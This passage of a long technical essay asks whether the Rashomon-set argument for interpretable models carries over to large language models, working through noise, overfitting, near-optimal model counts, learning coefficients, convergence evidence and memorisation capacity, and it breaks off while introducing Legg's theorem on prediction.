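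Scheibner and colleagues consider the possibility that all the text in a document depends on a hidden variable, such as its topic, which becomes clearer as one reads. If so, the randomness left once the variable is clear must be less than half a bit per character, or about 1.7 nats per token at the 4.79 characters per token of one model they used. They also say the measurements are consistent with an old conjecture that the uncertainty eventually falls to zero. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow decline to uncertainty about the text's effective grammar, but its mathematical model assumes this, and the paper does not measure it. The share of the loss that is truly random therefore remains unknown.

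The distinction doesn't matter for the first of the four steps. A borrower may default because of a layoff that was already planned when she applied. If none of the 23 columns records it, the outcome is as unpredictable from the data as a coin toss. Parikh points out that collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove ambiguity from unobserved variables; only different data or further assumptions can. For a language model, a longer context counts as different data.

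The distinction matters when someone proposes a simple model. If a company's name appears 8,000 characters back, its next mention is predictable to a model whose context reaches that far and noisy to a model that uses only the last few words. A model belongs to the Rashomon set only if it performs nearly as well as the best model in the class, which uses the long context, so noise that comes only from the simple model's short context doesn't help it qualify.

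### Whether randomness in text raises the variance

Under the 0-1 loss, more noise always means more variance. This isn't true of log loss. Suppose an outcome has two possible values and a model knows their exact probabilities:

| Probability of the likelier value | Variance of 0-1 loss | Variance of log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

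When the two values are equally likely, the model gives each a probability of one half and has a loss of 0.69 nats whichever occurs, so the loss doesn't vary. Log loss varies most when an outcome is usually predictable but sometimes surprising.

Text has many positions like that, so the first step can hold for language models. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) measured how far the loss on each token strays from what the model's own probabilities imply. On their fitted curve, this variation falls from about 0.39 for a model with a billion weights to 0.30 for one with ten billion, and levels off at 0.27. They suggest that the remaining variation reflects the randomness of the text, in which case a better model couldn't remove it.

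Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set more directly. Flipping labels at random with probability ρ multiplies the gap in 0-1 loss between any two models by 1 − 2ρ. With 20% noise, a gap of 5 percentage points becomes 3, so a model that was outside a 4-point tolerance is now within it. This happens because the noise affects every case, including those where the models disagree.

With log loss, a model's expected loss is the entropy of the text plus a term for how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The entropy is the same for every model, so it cancels when we compare a model with the best one. High entropy therefore doesn't shrink the difference in loss between models unless the randomness falls where they differ. For example, every model is bad at predicting the surname a novelist picks for a new character, but this doesn't reduce the extra loss of a model that can't match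 the brackets in a computer program.

Some parts of a text are much more random than others. Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context grows, a larger share of tokens becomes almost perfectly predictable. This accounted for about half of the fall in average uncertainty, and the rest came from gradual improvement in predicting the other tokens. Some of a language model's predictions are therefore noisy and others nearly noise-free, and a simple model that replaced it would still have to get the nearly noise-free ones right.

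### Why developers rarely see a gap to correct

Most large-scale pretraining has used each piece of text about once. In this *one-pass training*, the program measures the loss on each new batch of text before adjusting the weights to it, so every training loss is also a test on unseen text, and the gap in the second step doesn't appear. Finzi and colleagues report that the gap between training and test loss tends to be extremely small compared with the irreducible loss and the model's remaining error, at least when developers repeat the text only a few times.

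The trillions of training tokens do not by themselves explain why large models overfit little, because developers enlarge the model along with the data. Training that makes the best use of computing power keeps the ratio at about one weight for every 20 tokens. If overfitting depended only on that ratio, larger training runs would overfit as much as smaller ones.

Finzi and colleagues offer a better explanation. They prove a bound for language models that resembles the variance bound for the Rashomon set, mixing a little uniform guessing into the predictions to keep the loss finite. One term depends on how many bits of information the weights hold per training token. They estimate an upper limit on the total information from the training curve, and find that this limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. If both weights and tokens increase a hundredfold, the limit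 rises about tenfold, so the limit per token falls to about a tenth. As they acknowledge, this doesn't explain why the training curve has the shape it does.

Their bound also suggests that noise plays a small part. In a rough calculation for a typical model, the bound allows a gap of about 1.8 nats per token, and the loss variation contributes only about 0.03 of that (nearer 0.1 with the fitted values above). Most of the bound comes from the size of the model and the uniform guessing. The real gap is far smaller than 1.8 nats.

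Without a visible gap, nothing triggers the third step. Developers do watch the validation loss, but they usually respond to it by training a larger model. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with four times the computing power should roughly double the number of both weights and training tokens. Noise still matters, because a model learns more slowly from text with many surprises, but the remedy is more text, not a simpler class.

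Some developers choose smaller models than this rule gives, usually because small models are cheaper to run. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the four models in the entropy experiments, has 1.23 billion weights and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, or about 7,300 per weight. A cheaper model may be good enough for its users, but choosing it for its cost is not evidence that it predicts as well as a larger one.

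### When the text runs out

Overfitting returns when developers have to repeat their text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) start from estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year while web text grows by only 3%. To simulate a shortage of text, they used only 200 million tokens of web text and set no limit on computing power.

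With standard settings, a model of 300 million weights improved over the first passes through the text and then got worse. Even after the researchers tuned the number of passes for each size, a model of 1.4 billion weights did worse on held-out text than one of 600 million. They note that an early scaling study by Kaplan and others also found, in single-pass training, that adding weights without adding text eventually raised the loss. In these conditions the second and third steps work much as they do for tables, because validation reveals overfitting and a smaller model is the better choice.

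That changed when Kim and colleagues also tuned the weight decay, which penalises large weights. The usual value is 0.1, and they found that scarce text calls for far more:

| Weights in the model | Weights per training token | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.75 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.5 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 3.2 | 8 |

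With these settings, the loss fell with every increase in model size, although the largest model had 140 times as many weights per token as the Chinchilla rule recommends. The fitted curve approaches a loss of 3.43 nats as model size grows.

Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models worked even better. Three models of 300 million weights together had a lower loss than the 3.43 nats predicted for a single model of unlimited size. The projected limit for adding more models of that size was 3.34 nats, or 3.27 after further tuning. The best members for a very large group were trained with more passes over the text and less weight decay than the best single model, so each was more overfitted. Averaging cancels some of the members' individual errors, but it uses several networks that nobody can follow instead of one.

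These limits also show why an extrapolated floor is weak evidence about the text itself. The floor fell from 3.43 to 3.27 when the training method changed, even though the text stayed the same. The Chinchilla figure of 1.69 is better evidence about English because it comes from varying the amount of text as well as the number of weights, but it also depends on the training method.

### Whether the favoured models are simpler

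Semenova and co-authors count stronger regularisation as one way to simplify a model class, so heavy weight decay satisfies the third step as they state it. They also prove a version of the fourth step for linear regression with a similar penalty, where adding noise to the features has the same effect as strengthening the penalty and raises the Rashomon ratio.

This kind of simplicity doesn't help a reader much. A regression on 20 named features has 20 coefficients with or without the penalty, and a person can read them in both cases. A network with 1.4 billion weights still has 1.4 billion after weight decay, in the same layers and with the same steps of computation. Weight decay shrinks the weights but doesn't usually set them to exactly zero, so it doesn't leave a short list of connections to inspect. The experiments also favoured the largest network available, provided that the penalty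 was strong enough. So responding to noise with weight decay doesn't make a model easier to read the way choosing a shallower tree does.

Even the larger Rashomon ratio is uncertain for large generative models. Proposition 6 is about trees, and the regression result depends on the Rashomon set being an ellipsoid, whose volume has a formula. A neural network's Rashomon set has no such convenient shape. The ratio can also rise because a penalty has removed bad models from the class, without adding any readable ones.

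One result from the repeated-text experiments is more favourable to the argument. Kim and colleagues trained a single model of 300 million weights to imitate a group of eight such models. It kept 83% of the group's advantage over the best model of its size that they had trained directly on the text. Its loss was also below the 3.43 nats projected for an infinitely large single model. So a good model of that size existed, but ordinary training had failed to find it. Rudin similarly complained that people blamed small trees for the failings of CART, the program that searched for them.

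The small model lost 17% of the advantage in the imitation. Rudin and colleagues would expect some loss, because a model that has already been chosen acts as a complicated function without label noise, and they say that copying such a function usually means trading accuracy against simplicity. The copy also has 300 million weights, which is small only compared with the eight networks it imitates.

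## How many near-optimal language models there are and how much they differ

The argument's first premise is that the task has a large Rashomon set. A set can be large because it has very many members or because its members make up a large share of the model class. The hope of finding a readable model among them depends on how much they differ, which neither kind of size measures.

Experiments on small networks show that a larger set of near-optimal models can be less varied than a smaller one. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on tabular data and small images, changing one source of randomness at a time. Changing only the starting weights made accuracy vary more between runs, so fewer networks came within the tolerance, but those networks often disagreed more about individual cases.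 When only the order of the training data changed, more networks generally came within the tolerance and their predictions were more alike.

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on multiplicity in *Systemizing Multiplicity*. They place two models in the same Rashomon set if the models perform alike, and say the models show "multiplicity" only if they also differ on a second measure, such as predictions or complexity. For the Rashomon-set argument, the second measure is whether a person can follow a model's computation.

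### A vast number and a minute share

Suppose a toy network has a billion weights, each with 65,536 evenly spaced possible values (the number 16 bits can represent), and is near-optimal exactly when every weight falls in one particular tenth of its range. About 6,554 values of each weight qualify, so there are roughly 10^3,816,000,000 near-optimal settings, but the whole class has 10^4,816,000,000. The Rashomon ratio is therefore one tenth to the billionth power, or 10^−1,000,000,000.

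For finding a simple model, the ratio matters more than the number. Suppose that M simple models lie scattered at random through the class, a case that Semenova and colleagues also consider. If the ratio is r, each simple model has a chance r of being near-optimal, and the expected number of good ones is M × r. This reaches one when M = 1/r. The chance of at least one good simple model is then about 63%, and it rises to 99% when M is 4.6 times larger. Since each bit halves the possibilities, it takes log2(M) bits to name one member of a class of M models. This gives a rule of thumb:

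bits needed to name a member of the simple class ≈ log2(1 / Rashomon ratio)

Going from 63% to 99% confidence adds only 2.2 bits. The rule is derived here and is not a published theorem.

| Rashomon ratio | Where it might arise | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Some small tables | 3.3 |
| 0.2% | 2,000 good trees in a class of a million | 9 |
| 10^−100,000,000 | Toy network in which only a tenth of the weights matter | 332 million |
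| 10^−1,000,000,000 | Toy network in which every weight matters | 3.3 billion |

The first row is realistic. Parikh reports that Semenova and colleagues found ratios above 10% on benchmark datasets, even with strict tolerances. At that ratio, ten simple models scattered at random have a 65% chance of including a good one. For comparison, there are 41 billion decision trees of depth 3 or less on 16 features, each small enough to fit on an index card, and specifying one takes about 35 bits.

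The 3.3 billion bits in the last row are about 415 megabytes. The toy network takes up 2 gigabytes, so the guarantee only begins to hold for a "simple" class whose members are a fifth the size of the network they replace, and a model that large is too big for anyone to read.

People design a class of simple models to suit the task rather than scattering the models at random, so a well-designed class may well contain a good model even if its members take few bits to describe. The reason to expect success is then the fit between the class and the task, not the size of the Rashomon set.

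### Symmetry and redundancy

The toy case treats every weight as if it mattered separately, which makes the ratio too small. One reason is that real networks have symmetries. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the outputs exactly the same. A layer of 4,096 such units has about 10^13,020 possible orderings, so each near-optimal region has about that many copies elsewhere in the class. Counting these copies enormously increases the number of good models, but it removes only about 43,000 bits per layer from a total of 3.3 billion.

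Redundant weights matter far more. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of two weights that affect the loss only through their sum. If each weight ranges from −1 to 1 and the model is near-optimal when the sum is within 0.1 of zero, the near-optimal pairs form a diagonal strip that covers about 10% of the square. If both weights had to be within 0.1 of zero, only 1% of the square would qualify. In effect, one of the two weights is free. If 90% of the toy network's weights were free in this way, the requirement would fall from 3.3 billion bits to 332 million, which is still a 42-megabyte file.

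Neither correction adds variety. The points along the middle of the strip all have the same sum and give the same outputs, and reordering the units doesn't change the outputs either. If one of these networks is unreadable, the others are too.

How much weight such duplicates should get is partly a matter of choice. Semenova and colleagues define the Rashomon volume with a prior, a weighting over the functions in the class, and let the analyst define the volume to suit the problem. Weighting all parameter settings equally favours functions that the network can produce in many ways. An analyst who gave most of the weight to short computer programs would get a different ratio for the same set of models. A neural network's Rashomon ratio therefore depends on the chosen weighting, and choosing one that favours simple models assumes part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

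### Counting outputs

Counting distinct sets of predictions instead of models also removes the duplicates. On a table with n yes-or-no cases, a model's *pattern* is its list of n answers. The *pattern Rashomon ratio* is the number of different patterns that the near-optimal models produce, divided by the number that the whole class can produce. Networks that differ only in the order of their units count once, because their answers are identical.

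This works less well for text, because almost any change to a language model's weights alters at least one of its output probabilities in some late decimal place. If only exact matches count as the same pattern, nearly all the near-duplicates are counted separately again. One could instead record only the most likely token at each position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 1,000 positions allow up to 10^4,699 patterns, so the number of possible patterns wouldn't limit the count. But the loss depends on the probabilities, and two models with the same most likely tokens can have very different losses. Rounding the log-probabilities keeps more information, but then the ratio depends on how coarsely the analyst rounds.

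Even a perfect count of output patterns would miss differences in interpretability between models that give the same outputs, and the argument depends on those differences. If a person can follow the steps of one such model but not another, the two still share a pattern and count as one model.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, try to measure how much of the class a trained network's neighbourhood takes up. They start from the trained weights and move in a random direction until the predictions have changed by a set amount. They measure this change with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the altered model's extra loss per token on text that follows the original model's probabilities. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the region's volume. They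 weight the volume by the distribution of starting weights, so the result estimates the probability that a randomly initialised network behaves like the trained one before any training.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000 at a limit of 0.01 nats.

By the rule of thumb, this corresponds to 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. That is suspiciously high, because the model's own file, stored at 16 bits per weight, has only about 500 million bits and already identifies a near-optimal model. One reason for the excess is that the weights can move very far in some directions, which account for most of the volume. Random sampling nearly always misses these directions, so a typical estimate of the volume is much too small. Scherlis and Belrose raise their estimates by steering the sampling towards flatter directions,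 using information that the training program already stores, but they say it is unclear how close the results are to the true volume. Another reason is that training can move the weights far from where random starting weights usually fall, which lowers the probability of landing in the region at random, however large it is.

The estimate also covers only the region around one trained model. The Rashomon set includes the reordered copies and every other region with a low enough loss, and nobody knows how many such regions there are, so the estimate doesn't measure the Rashomon ratio. But the number of other regions would need to have hundreds of millions of digits before the rule of thumb gave a class that fits on an index card.

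The trends are more trustworthy than the absolute figures. As Pythia 31M trained, the volume around it shrank, so a better model occupied a smaller share of the class. Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, one of which they had trained to do well on its training data but badly on held-out pictures. The volume around that classifier was smaller. They take this as support for the *volume hypothesis*, which says that training tends to find models that generalise well because such models occupy more of the parameter space.

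The volume hypothesis resembles the Rashomon-set argument in that both connect a large volume of good models with simplicity, but the kind of simplicity differs. A function that takes up a lot of volume doesn't need precise weights, but this doesn't imply that a person can understand what the weights do.

### The learning coefficient

*Singular learning theory*, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, describes how the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Leaving out a slowly changing logarithmic factor, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of a minimum is

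V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the *learning coefficient*. If all d weights matter separately, λ is d/2. A direction in which the weights can move without affecting the loss contributes nothing to λ, and one in which the loss rises unusually slowly contributes less than a half. Neural networks have many such directions, so their λ is below d/2.

The code length in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published measure to the bits rule. If the receiver already has the architecture and the code gives shorter names to models with more volume around them, the sender needs about log(total volume / V(ε)) bits to specify a model. For small ε, this grows as λ × log2(1/ε).

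A tolerance strict enough to protect the rare facts in the earlier example makes the guarantee much harder to use. For a network with a billion weights that all matter, λ is 500 million, and by the formula, tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 nats adds 3.3 billion bits. If λ were a tenth as large, the same change would still add 332 million bits.

Nobody can calculate λ for a large language model, so researchers estimate it by randomly sampling weights near the trained ones and averaging the rise in loss. Urdshals and colleagues did this for Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They then rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats. Over much of training, the number of rounding levels a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ (R² of at least 0.98). This is good evidence that the estimates reflect how precisely the weights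 have to be set. But 0.5 nats is fifty times the tolerance used here, and the estimates depend on the sampling settings. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) had already questioned whether earlier evidence showed that the method was accurate for large networks.

Ji and colleagues found a more specific problem in Pythia-1B, which has a billion weights. With standard settings, the sampling program moved each weight by several times its typical size and the model's predictions changed, so the program was often outside the region it was supposed to measure. They repeated the measurement while keeping the predictions nearly fixed and changing one of the network's 144 components at a time. The number of directions that mattered then kept growing as they looked more closely. In the finest range they examined, looking ten times more closely multiplied it by about four. A single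 value of λ may therefore describe the region poorly at any tolerance a developer would use.

The learning coefficient λ also affects how much near-optimal models differ. *Patterning* (2026) explains that, among algorithms with equal loss, λ determines which one a Bayesian learner favours. Suppose a network can solve a task in two ways that have equal loss but values of λ that differ by 50. At ε = 0.01, the solution with the lower λ occupies about 10^100 times as much volume, if the constants are similar. A difference of 50 is negligible when λ is in the millions, but it would be enough for one kind of computation to fill almost the whole Rashomon set. A readable solution could exist in the remainder, but the remainder would be so small that the size of the whole set would be no evidence for it.

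### How far the predictions can differ

The next-token loss limits how much near-optimal models can disagree. If the best model in the class gives the true probabilities, then any model whose loss is within 0.01 nats of the best model's has an average KL divergence of at most 0.01 nats from the truth. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability it gives to any group of tokens is off by at most about 7 percentage points on average, so two such models differ by at most about 14 points on average.

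Real models are further from the true distribution, so the limits are looser. For a model whose loss is 0.25 nats above the irreducible level, as in the earlier compute example, the limits are about 35 and 71 points. But they tighten as models improve, and randomness in the text doesn't loosen them the way label noise does for credit data.

Retraining the same network from different random seeds shows how much models differ under ordinary training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five training runs at each of several sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, by measuring the KL divergence between the runs on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The runs first grew more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then moved apart as they began to use context, even though every run's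 loss kept falling. After about 2,000 training steps, runs of the larger models slowly converged again. Runs of the smallest models did not, and ended training about as far apart as they had started.

The runs agreed closely on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the beginning. Two training runs may therefore agree on grammar but learn different rare facts. This matters to anyone who relies on those facts, but a network that has learned different facts is no easier to interpret. The experiment is also weak evidence about the largest models, which have over a thousand times as many weights as the largest Pythia model in the comparison.

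*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 models from different developers. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when their architectures and developers differed. Part of this agreement may come from shared training text or faulty answer keys, so it doesn't prove that the models work alike inside. But it does mean that competing chatbots vary less than you would expect from the number of companies.

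### Different computations with the same outputs

Models can produce the same outputs in different ways. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained small networks to choose actions by imitating an expert. They used a formal verification program to find networks that behaved identically in every situation they could reach. The inputs' order of importance differed between some of these networks. Verification is a stronger test than the usual comparison of accuracies because it rules out hidden differences in behaviour within the tested environment. However, a ranking of inputs only roughly describes a computation, and the networks were far smaller than a language model.

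*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports distinct algorithms in another small case, networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. All the networks placed the numbers on circles. Some then combined two numbers by adding their angles. Others averaged the two points on the circle and computed the answer from the position of the average. Modest changes to the architecture and training settings determined which method a network learned. Both methods are readable once someone has worked them out, so variety inside the Rashomon set is useful here to a person looking for an explanation.

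Nested brackets are a less encouraging case. A program can close brackets correctly by keeping a list of the open ones and checking the last. Some trained networks do something similar with *attention*, the mechanism that lets a network draw on earlier tokens. But Ji and colleagues cite work by Wen and others (2023) in which networks solve the task without attending to the last open bracket. So a good network may use a different method even when a task has a known, readable algorithm.

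Apart from the question of how many near-optimal models exist, researchers can also find several explanations for a single network. A *circuit* is a set of components that together account for a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate circuit in small networks trained on logical functions. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found eight attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that partly replace one another in processing brackets. Removing all eight together did far more damage than the total from removing each one alone. A researcher who removes one head at a time could therefore leave out heads that a researcher who removes groups would include.

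Results like these make it harder to tell whether two networks differ, because two circuit diagrams may differ only in how the researchers drew them. They don't add models to the Rashomon set. Eight interchangeable heads belong to one network, and listing them in different ways doesn't produce a second network that is easier to follow.

### Whether large models converge

All the clear examples of different algorithms come from small networks on narrow tasks. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins have argued for a *contravariance principle*, which says that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are for a system of a given kind to solve it. For example, far fewer devices can recognise thousands of objects from any angle than can tell light from dark.

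In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that as neural networks grow and take on more tasks, their internal representations (the lists of numbers that stand for an input inside the network) converge on a shared model of the world. One reason they give is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Next-token prediction involves many tasks, since the text includes arithmetic, law, gossip and computer code, so language models' representations should be among the most constrained.

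Huh and colleagues compared which items different networks represent as similar. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. The researchers also compared language models with image models, using about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to the image model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to the language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. Better language models had more overlap with image models. The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Random matching would give about 0.01, so the agreement isn't just chance, but the researchers ask whether 0.16 counts as strong alignment or leaves major differences to explain.

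Gröger, Wen and Brbić later questioned these measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They show that common similarity scores tend to rise with the width and depth of the networks, even when the networks have nothing in common. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly mismatched items, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared, but the agreement about which items are near neighbours remained. The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim, that good models group similar things together, better than the claim that they share one representation of the world.

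Another objection is that the agreement may come from the training method. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that draw the same picture. People had bred some of the networks on a website over many generations by choosing pictures they liked, and the researchers trained others to reproduce the same picture with the usual gradient method. The outputs were nearly identical. In the bred networks, single units often controlled a meaningful part of the picture, such as the opening of a mouth, while in the trained networks the same information was scattered and tangled across units. This is the most favourable evidence for the Rashomon-set argument in this literature, because a more readable network existed and gave nearly the same output, but ordinary training did not find it. Whether anything similar is true of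 language models is unknown.

The seed experiments partially support the convergence hypotheses. Larger Pythia models agreed more than smaller ones, but only up to 410 million weights, and the experiments compared only the models' outputs. Networks with the same architecture, training method and dataset would likely have much in common even if the task did not require it.

### Consequences for the first premise

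Convergence would help people who try to explain trained networks, because an explanation of one model would carry over to others, but it would weaken the Rashomon-set argument. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 near-optimal models, each with a 1% chance of being readable. If the chances are independent, at least one model is almost certain (99.996%) to be readable. If all 1,000 do the same computation with different weights, either all of them are readable or none are, so the chance stays at 1% no matter how many more the developer trains.

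Language models probably fall somewhere between these cases, but most of the known differences between near-optimal models give no reason to expect that some are much easier to follow than the rest. Reordering units or changing redundant weights produces a vast number of near-optimal settings that all perform the same computation, and training with different seeds changes the predictions for rare words. The first premise is therefore true of language models if it is about the number of good models, but the argument also requires near-optimal models that compute their predictions in substantially different ways. The most likely place to find such models is outside the usual architecture and training method.

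## Whether simple models can come close to a language model

The argument's second premise is that simple models lie close to all the good complex ones. In support of it, Semenova and colleagues list results from approximation theory, which studies how well one kind of function can imitate another. One result covers functions that divide the inputs into N pieces and give a single answer within each piece, as a decision tree does with its leaves. If the target is a smooth function of d features and the pieces form a fixed grid, the error is at most

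C × N^(−1/d)

where C depends on how steeply the target changes. Halving the error means halving the width of the pieces along every feature, which takes 2^d times as many of them. That is about 1,000 times as many for 10 features, 8.4 million for the 23 features in the credit data, and 10^301 for 1,000 features. A language model that reads 1,000 earlier tokens has at least 1,000 features.

This bound covers the worst case, the hardest function that meets the smoothness condition. Real tasks can be much easier. On the credit data, a tree with seven leaves came within about two points of the best model. Default seems to depend mostly on a few features, and a tree can use all its splits on those. If only three of the 23 features mattered, halving the error would take 8 times as many pieces.

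Text also has structure, since sentences follow a grammar, phrases recur, and most earlier tokens have little bearing on the next one. Language models must be exploiting this structure, because they predict well with billions of weights rather than 10^301. But the tokens that matter change from one position to the next. A verb depends on its subject, a closing bracket on the opening one, and a surname perhaps on a name several pages back. A tree can ignore the same 20 columns of the credit data for every applicant, but there is no position in a text that it can always ignore. Nobody can follow the networks that best exploit the structure of text, so the structure alone doesn't show that a readable model could do the same.

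Another result in the list doesn't depend on the number of features. Any function with values between m and M can be approximated to within (M − m)/2N by dividing its inputs into N pieces and assigning a constant to each. If 1% of uniform guessing is mixed into a large model's predictions, so that their log-probabilities range from −15.4 to 0, 770 constants can approximate those log-probabilities to within 0.01 everywhere. But the pieces can have any shape. One piece would consist of every combination of context and next token whose log-probability lies between −3.02 and −3.00, and the obvious way to find out whether a combination belongs there is to run the large model. So a model with few pieces is simple only if the pieces are easy to describe.

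### How many facts a predictor has to hold

A text predictor needs some facts that don't follow from any general rule, such as a stranger's date of birth. Missing one rare fact adds almost nothing to the average loss, as the earlier arithmetic showed, so the importance of these facts depends on how many a model can omit before the losses add up.

Suppose that one token in 20 depends on a specific fact, and that a model does 10 nats worse on such a token if it lacks the fact. Suppose also that there are ten million such facts, and that the nth most common comes up 1/n as often as the most common. A model with none of the facts would then be 0.5 nats per token worse, on average, than a model with all of them. To stay within 0.01 nats, a model could lack the needed fact only 2% of the time, so it would have to hold the 7.2 million most common facts. If only one token in 200 depended on such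 a fact, it would need about 350,000. It could omit them all only if they mattered for no more than one token in 1,000. These frequencies are guesses, but they show that a model can lack thousands of facts and stay within a tolerance, yet still need hundreds of thousands of others.

Invented biographies give a rough estimate of how much information a fact contains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies for up to 20 million invented people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. The employer determined the city of work. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which uses the same design, puts the information in one biography at 47.6 bits, excluding the name, or about 9.5 bits for each of the five independent facts.

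A printed page holds about 3,000 characters. A biography written in full sentences like those in the experiment takes about 330, so a page holds nine people. In a compact code with 64 symbols, each character carries 6 bits, so the page holds 18,000 bits. That is enough for about 260 people with their names, or about 380 people (1,900 facts) without them. Without names, the 7.2 million facts would fill about 3,700 pages, and the 350,000 facts about 180. A page that a person could read without a codebook would hold far fewer facts, and it would also need room for the rules of the language.

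### How much networks store

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a network can store by training models of many sizes on varying numbers of biographies. From how accurately a model recalled the details, they calculated the smallest number of bits it must have stored. The result was about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. At 2 bits per weight, the 7.2 million facts would fit in a network of about 33 million weights, which is very small by current standards. A network with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

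In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the usual architecture for language models) on meaningless sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such a sequence contains 704 bits and no pattern, so a model can predict it only by storing it. They measured how many bits the trained model would save someone transmitting the sequences. As they added sequences to the training data, the total number of bits saved rose and then levelled off.

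Two other experiments give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures storage of random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures storage in a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model.

| Experiment | What the model had to store | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit weights | Random token sequences | 3.5 |
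| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit weights | Random token sequences | 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random token sequences, in the extra weights | at least 2.0 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |

The figures vary by a factor of nearly five, so none of them is a universal constant. But in the experiments that varied model size, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Even without experiments, we know that a model can't hold more bits than it takes to write the model down, so a seven-leaf tree can't store a thousand birthdays, however well its splits are chosen.

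### Why memorising can improve accuracy

A simple model that leaves out rare facts may predict new text less accurately. In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman explained why an accurate learner may have to keep such facts. Suppose a collection of bird photographs covers thousands of species, most of them rare and many appearing only once. Some of these single photographs show a species that will turn up again in new pictures, and others show an oddity that never will, but the learner has no way to tell them apart. If it ignores them all, it fails on every rare species that returns. The most accurate policy is therefore to memorise all of them, including the useless ones.

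In Feldman's model, each example that the learner fails to fit lowers its accuracy by an amount on the order of 1/n, where n is the size of the training set. The loss from one example is negligible, but a learner that ignored 200,000 out of a million could lose many percentage points. In 2021 he and several colleagues constructed tasks, including a version of next-symbol prediction, in which any sufficiently accurate model must retain nearly all the information in a large part of its training data.

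How far this applies to language models depends on how much of the loss comes from the rare cases. A model with 8 billion weights, at 3.6 bits each, can store about 29 billion bits. If its training text has 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, so most of its accurate predictions must come from patterns shared by many texts. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to rely on general patterns. When the training set was large enough and carefully deduplicated, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen.

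So a language model contains general patterns as well as a store of facts, and nobody knows how short a description of the patterns could be. The storage argument rules out a text predictor that fits on an index card, at least at a tolerance like 0.01 nats. A longer predictor could still be readable. A list of a million birthdays is long, but every line is easy to check, and a large model might be traceable in the same way.

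### What Legg's theorem proves

A theorem about prediction in general may bear on whether the patterns can be simple. Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. He measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and predicts the next digit. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

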